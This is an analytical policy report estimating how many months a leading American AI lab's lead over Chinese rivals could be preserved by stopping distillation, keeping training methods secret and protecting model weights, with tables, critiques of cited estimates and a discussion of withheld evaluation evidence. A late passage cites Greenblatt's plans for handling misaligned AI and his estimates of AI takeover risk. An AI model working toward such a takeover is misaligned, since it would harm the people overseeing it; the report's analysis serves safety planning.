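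When AI runs the research, individual training methods lose value sooner because the leader replaces them sooner. But a continuing supply of secret methods can become more valuable, since each month of research yields more of them. The calculations below start with effective compute growing 30-fold a year and methods improving sixfold a year. They then double the overall pace while chips keep arriving at the old rate.

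| What the leader keeps secret | Months preserved at the old pace | Months preserved at double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| One method that makes a follower three times as efficient | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| All new methods, for an extra six months | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| All new methods, if AI helps the follower find them in half the extra time | – | 2.3 |

Each month in the last column covers twice as much capability as a month in the previous column. The last row may be the most realistic, because followers can also use AI to rediscover methods.

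### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is itself an example of secrecy meant to protect a lead. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so outsiders can't check the evidence on whether compute will limit the acceleration of AI R&D.

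Outsiders can't easily tell how much lead this preserved. With effective compute growing 30-fold a year, information has to make a follower a third more efficient to shorten the lead by one month. At double that pace, it has to make the follower about three quarters more efficient. Learning a training recipe might do that, but learning only a growth rate almost certainly would not. Evidence about which parts of research AI speeds up most could be more useful to a rival, because it would show where to put chips. But every rival can already learn from METR's published conclusion that automating research is worth the effort.

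The harm to outside oversight is clearer. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers might have read it differently. They can't check the 80% estimate against the underlying data, so they have to rely on METR. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

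A similar difference between public and private evidence had appeared in August. In its public risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In the private version, it said that an overall speed-up of more than twofold was plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in that version.

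The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

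More people could check the evidence without rivals seeing it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report. Either step would make oversight depend less on one evaluator's judgement, but each additional reader could leak the contents.

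## Which closure buys the most time

Stopping distillation would probably lengthen the lead more than keeping methods secret or preventing theft, but protecting the weights matters most to a leader that needs its lead on a particular date. For a leader six months ahead, completely cutting off rivals' access to its outputs and training methods might preserve another five or six months. The measures a lab could realistically take within a year might preserve about two months. These totals are illustrative because they combine estimates that nobody has tested together.

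### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028* paper, published in May 2026, estimates a lead of 12 to 24 months if distillation and the evasion of chip controls ended. This is the best-known combined estimate, but the paper gives no derivation and doesn't break the range down by measure. The range also doesn't measure the effect of complete secrecy, because it includes chip controls, which aren't a form of secrecy, and the paper's proposals leave out stronger protection for weights and training methods.

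The paper cites a study estimating that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which allows a rough check of Anthropic's range. At g = 30, a 12-month lead means 30 times the follower's effective compute, so the leader's methods would also have to be 2.7 times as efficient (30 ÷ 11). If methods improve sixfold a year, that is about seven months of progress. A 24-month lead means 900 times the effective compute (30 × 30), so the methods would have to be 82 times as efficient, which is about two and a half years of progress. Rivals reproduced most of AlphaFold 2 and o1 within about four to seven months, so the lower end of the range looks possible, but the upper end doesn't unless the compute gap grows far beyond elevenfold.

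The upper end is easier to defend as a future gap. In the scenario in Anthropic's paper, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. If stricter controls held the growth of a Chinese developer's effective compute to tenfold a year, a developer that needed 24 months to catch up would be behind by a factor of 100. A leader with 11 times the compute would then need methods nine times as efficient, which is a lead in methods of about 15 months. A 12-month gap would require no advantage in methods.

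Anthropic has a financial interest in the policies it recommends. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told Fortune (2026) that Alibaba's alleged distillation could help Anthropic's offering by making the company look strategically important, or hurt it by making investors doubt that it can defend its technical lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that Anthropic's paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. The estimate could still be right, but Anthropic has reason to be optimistic about the combined effect of two policies it is lobbying for.

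At g = 30, a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of only about eight months, so a gap of several months is roughly what successful chip controls should produce. This weakens the objection in The Register's *Anthropic urges Uncle Sam to kneecap China's AI ambitions before 2028*, which asks how successful the controls can have been if Chinese labs are only several months behind.

### Other combined estimates

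Most other estimates are vaguer. Scott Alexander implied in a blog post that smuggled chips and stolen technology together save China about three years, but did not show how. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) argues that without distillation the American lead "might be far larger than seven months". Mahmood's evidence is that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, which could result from repeatedly distilling American models and releasing the results. However, Epoch AI guesses that the gap has stayed steady because the compute ratio has barely changed.

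The defence and foreign policy outlet War on the Rocks concedes that distillation's contribution is hard to quantify, but argues that China's other advantages could not have overcome its shortage of hardware. It puts the American share of high-end AI compute at roughly three quarters and China's at 15%. That fivefold difference predicts a gap of 5.7 months at g = 30. CAISI measured a gap of about six months for GLM-5.2, so the hardware figures alone give little reason to think distillation has made a large difference.

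AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends the scenario in *AI 2027*, where China steals both methods and weights but stays three to six months behind through 2028. It argues that chip controls are the most important policy for helping the United States win the race. It forecasts that a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink almost to nothing by 2030 if enforcement is weak, but that a large lead could last until 2035 or beyond if enforcement is strong.

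### The channels in one table

The table below puts the earlier estimates together, all at g = 30.

- **Starting gap:** The three values are close to Raschka's result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, CAISI's for GLM-5.2 and scaling01's forecast for Moonshot.
- **Distillation:** Epoch AI's guess of a "several-fold" efficiency gain becomes a gain of two, three or four.
- **Methods:** A follower learns each method from a leak after three months, or finds it alone after nine. The columns assume that 30%, about half or all of the leader's gains from methods are proprietary. The two lower shares come from Mertens and colleagues.
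- **Weights:** The yearly chance of theft is 2%, 10% or 30%, and a theft leaves the leader one month ahead. These chances are invented.

| Months | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting gap | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Preserved by stopping distillation | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Preserved by keeping methods secret | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Average yearly loss avoided by protecting weights | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
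| Simple total of the three closures | 3.4 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Lead with every channel closed | 6.4 | 11.6 | 17.1 |

The last row leaves out the figure for weights, because preventing a theft keeps the existing lead instead of extending it.

If chip controls also cut off China's smuggled and rented chips, which make up just over half its compute, the average Chinese developer would fall another 2.6 months behind. Stopping distillation and removing those chips would extend a six-month lead to 12.5 months, just inside Anthropic's range.

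The starting gap is the best-supported row, though it is still disputed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, estimated in June 2026 that the American lead was six to nine months. The article also cites Stanford's AI Index as suggesting that the lead in model quality has largely disappeared.

The distillation row is much harder to test. Another paper titled *Adversarial Distillation*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), explains why nobody has run a direct test on a Chinese model. Outsiders have neither the model nor the distilled data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

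A small lead may itself be the result of large leaks, so the low and high columns are not worst and best cases. If the leader is only three months ahead because leaks help the follower so much, closing them could preserve the 8.1 months in the high column and raise the lead to 11.1. Relatedly, Wildeford and Bearman think distillation could lead Americans to overestimate what Chinese labs can do on their own. They compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in missile production.

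### Why the rows do not add up

A follower that loses one channel can rely more on another, so adding up the separate effects of closing each channel is unreliable. In a hypothetical example, leaked methods alone would make a follower twice as efficient, frontier outputs alone three times, and both together only four times, because they provide some of the same information.

| What the leader closes | Follower's efficiency | Months preserved |
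|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | none |
| Outputs only | 2 | 2.4 |
| Methods only | 3 | 1.0 |
| Both | 1 | 4.9 |

Here, closing both channels preserves 4.9 months, more than the 3.4 months from adding the separate closures. The sum is too high instead if an analyst measures what each channel would give a follower that had no other. Outputs would then appear to be worth 3.9 months and methods 2.4, a total of 6.3. Epoch AI's estimate relies mainly on open models, whose developers had different alternatives from those of a Chinese lab, so the totals in the combined table could be too high or too low.

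Chips and model outputs can replace each other too. CNAS describes distillation, espionage and obtaining more chips as three ways around American chip controls. Distillation saves a follower compute, so it undermines export controls, as Anthropic argued in February. But Anthropic later pointed out in a paper that a follower still needs a minimum amount of compute to use the outputs, so taking away enough chips could make distillation less useful.

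If the White House is right about Moonshot's chips in Thailand and its distillation of Fable 5, Kimi K3 may have benefited from both routes, and closing only one would have left Moonshot with the other.

Cutting off API outputs could also give followers more reason to steal training data, or to steal the weights and generate their own answers. Hackers took four terabytes of data from the training-data supplier Mercor in spring 2026, and Toner told the Senate that much of it could probably help train advanced models.

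When one Chinese lab gets past an American lab's defences, open-weight releases can spread the gains to other labs. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains from an American model, others can freely distil from that developer's model. Suppose five Chinese labs each have an independent one-in-five chance of getting past an American lab's defences. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, and if it releases its weights, the other four benefit as well.

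Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how gains pass from American frontier models to Chinese open-weight models and then to Western labs, which can lawfully train on the Chinese models but not on outputs from GPT or Claude. An American lab that stopped Chinese distillers might therefore also slow some of the American labs behind it.

### Checking the total against the compute gap

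The comparison of spending and capability suggested that followers do about twice as well as their compute predicts. In the middle column, outputs and leaked methods together make a follower almost five times as efficient. Both figures can be right only if the leader has an advantage that the leaks partly offset. The next table gives the size of that advantage, assuming the leader has ten times the follower's compute.

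| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net factor implied by the starting gap | 4.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Efficiency gain from outputs and leaked methods | 2.7 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Efficiency advantage the leader would need | none | 2.7 | 13 |
| The same advantage in months of progress in methods | none | 7 | 17 |

The middle column passes this check. Without leaks, the follower's methods would be about seven months behind the leader's, which is close to how long rivals took to reproduce the known breakthroughs. In the high column, the gap would have to be 17 months, longer than any documented delay, so that column's total is probably too high. In the low column, leaks explain too little, and followers would need another 1.6-fold advantage from uncounted chips or their own inventions, which is quite possible.

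The result depends on the follower's size. If the closest follower had a fifth of the leader's compute instead of a tenth, the middle column would require the leader's methods to be 11 months ahead. A total of six months is therefore harder to believe for a company as large as Alibaba than for a start-up.

### Ranking the closures

No closure comes first on every test. The orders below use the middle column.

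| Test | Order | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain in lead | Distillation, methods, weights | Followers find substitutes, or the leader's research speeds up |
| Protection against sudden loss | Weights, methods, distillation | The lead is already short |
| Feasibility within a year | Distillation, weights, methods | The lab cannot afford to withhold its best model |

Stopping distillation preserves 3.9 months of lead, more than twice the 1.7 months preserved by keeping methods secret, but that advantage may not last. If followers could eventually replace most of the lost outputs with paid experts and other models, stopping distillation would preserve only 1.4 months. Keeping methods secret would also preserve more time, 2.4 months compared with 1.9, if faster research doubled the leader's overall pace and followers didn't rediscover methods any faster.

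Aschenbrenner's claim in *Lock Down the Labs* implies that closing off methods would buy by far the most time, over eight months, but only if the methods stayed exclusive for at least 15 months.

Protecting the weights could rank first on this test only if the yearly chance of theft exceeded 78% with a six-month lead, or 37% with an 11.6-month lead. At those rates, the average loss from theft would equal the 3.9 months lost to distillation.

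**Sudden loss.** A theft could shorten a six-month lead by five months almost at once. A leaked method that made a follower three times as efficient would shorten the lead by 3.9 months, but only after the follower had trained a new model. Distillation is the least likely to cause a sudden loss because followers already do it and the measured gap includes its effect. If the lead were three months, a theft would shorten it by just two months, and a major leak of methods could shorten it by more.

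**Feasibility.** A lab can stop followers from distilling its newest model by withholding it from sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If the lab needs the revenue, this closure ranks last instead of first, because distillation through a public API is hard to prevent. CNAS describes a large trade in reselling access to American models. One Chinese reseller lists banned accounts as an ordinary business expense, and the leading reseller of Claude access has completed more than 50,000 transactions. Frontier labs can also miss distillation through cloud companies. Amazon's cloud business, for example, promises customers that it will not share their requests or the answers with the models' developers.

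Weights come second because relatively few people and servers need to handle them. However, *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies only at roughly RAND's level 3, and level 5 is unlikely to be available before 2028. Methods come last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that labs can probably begin the first three levels of protection for methods today, but expect the two highest levels to disrupt daily work more for methods than for weights.

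A lab's likely gain over the next year is much smaller than the totals for complete closure. If it stopped 90% of distillation from its outputs, it might preserve a third of the 3.9 months, or 1.3 months. If its methods took five months to leak instead of three, it might preserve another half a month, assuming about half of its gains were proprietary. The total is 1.8 months, but a 5% slowdown from the extra security would subtract 0.6 months in the first year. This estimate is optimistic because no lab has shown that it can stop 90% of distillation while selling its best model to the public.

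A lab that plans to pause should secure its weights first, even though the average loss from theft is small. Distillation and leaked methods shorten the lead by an amount the lab can roughly plan for, but a theft could end the pause. Toner also calls the weights the highest priority for protection and warns that focusing too narrowly on distillation could divert attention from other threats.

### What a cautious leader could spend

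Greenblatt's plans for addressing the risk of misaligned AI help show how useful these months would be. Plan C allows two to nine months for a leading company, Plan B allows one to three years with US government backing, and Plan A allows ten years with strong international cooperation.

| Lead over foreign followers | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
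| After a year of realistic measures, before any slowdown | about 5 months | about 8 months | about 11 months |
| With outputs and methods completely closed | 6.4 months | 11.6 months | 17.1 months |

The middle row adds the same two months in each column. Realistic measures would give a company more time within or slightly beyond Plan C but would not reach Plan B's one-year minimum. Complete closure would nearly reach that minimum in the middle column but would probably need the kind of government help that Plan B already assumes.

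Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent a takeover. These are personal judgements, and the plans differ in political will as well as time, so the estimates don't show how much one extra month would reduce the risk.

A company acting alone could not use most of its lead over China, because its closest American rival may be only zero to two months behind. The US government could make the whole lead usable by holding every American lab to the same pace.

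Leaks can also reduce how much lead a developer loses by slowing down. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a more recent version of Plan C that assumes a lead of one to 12 months, argues that an early slowdown is "basically free" if leaked models and methods drive most of China's progress. In an invented example, a follower gets 80% of its progress from the leader, and the leader halves its pace. The follower then slows to 60% of its earlier pace (20% + half of 80%). Over six months, the leader loses only 0.6 months of lead, compared with three months against a follower that makes all its own progress.

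The example assumes the follower has already absorbed everything that leaked earlier. If it still had a backlog of outputs and methods, it could keep its old pace for a while. Closing the channels beforehand would give the leader a longer initial lead, but each month of slowing down would then use up more of it.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario, Plan A, in which action by the American and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Completely closing off outputs and methods preserves about eight months even in the high column, less than a tenth of that delay.
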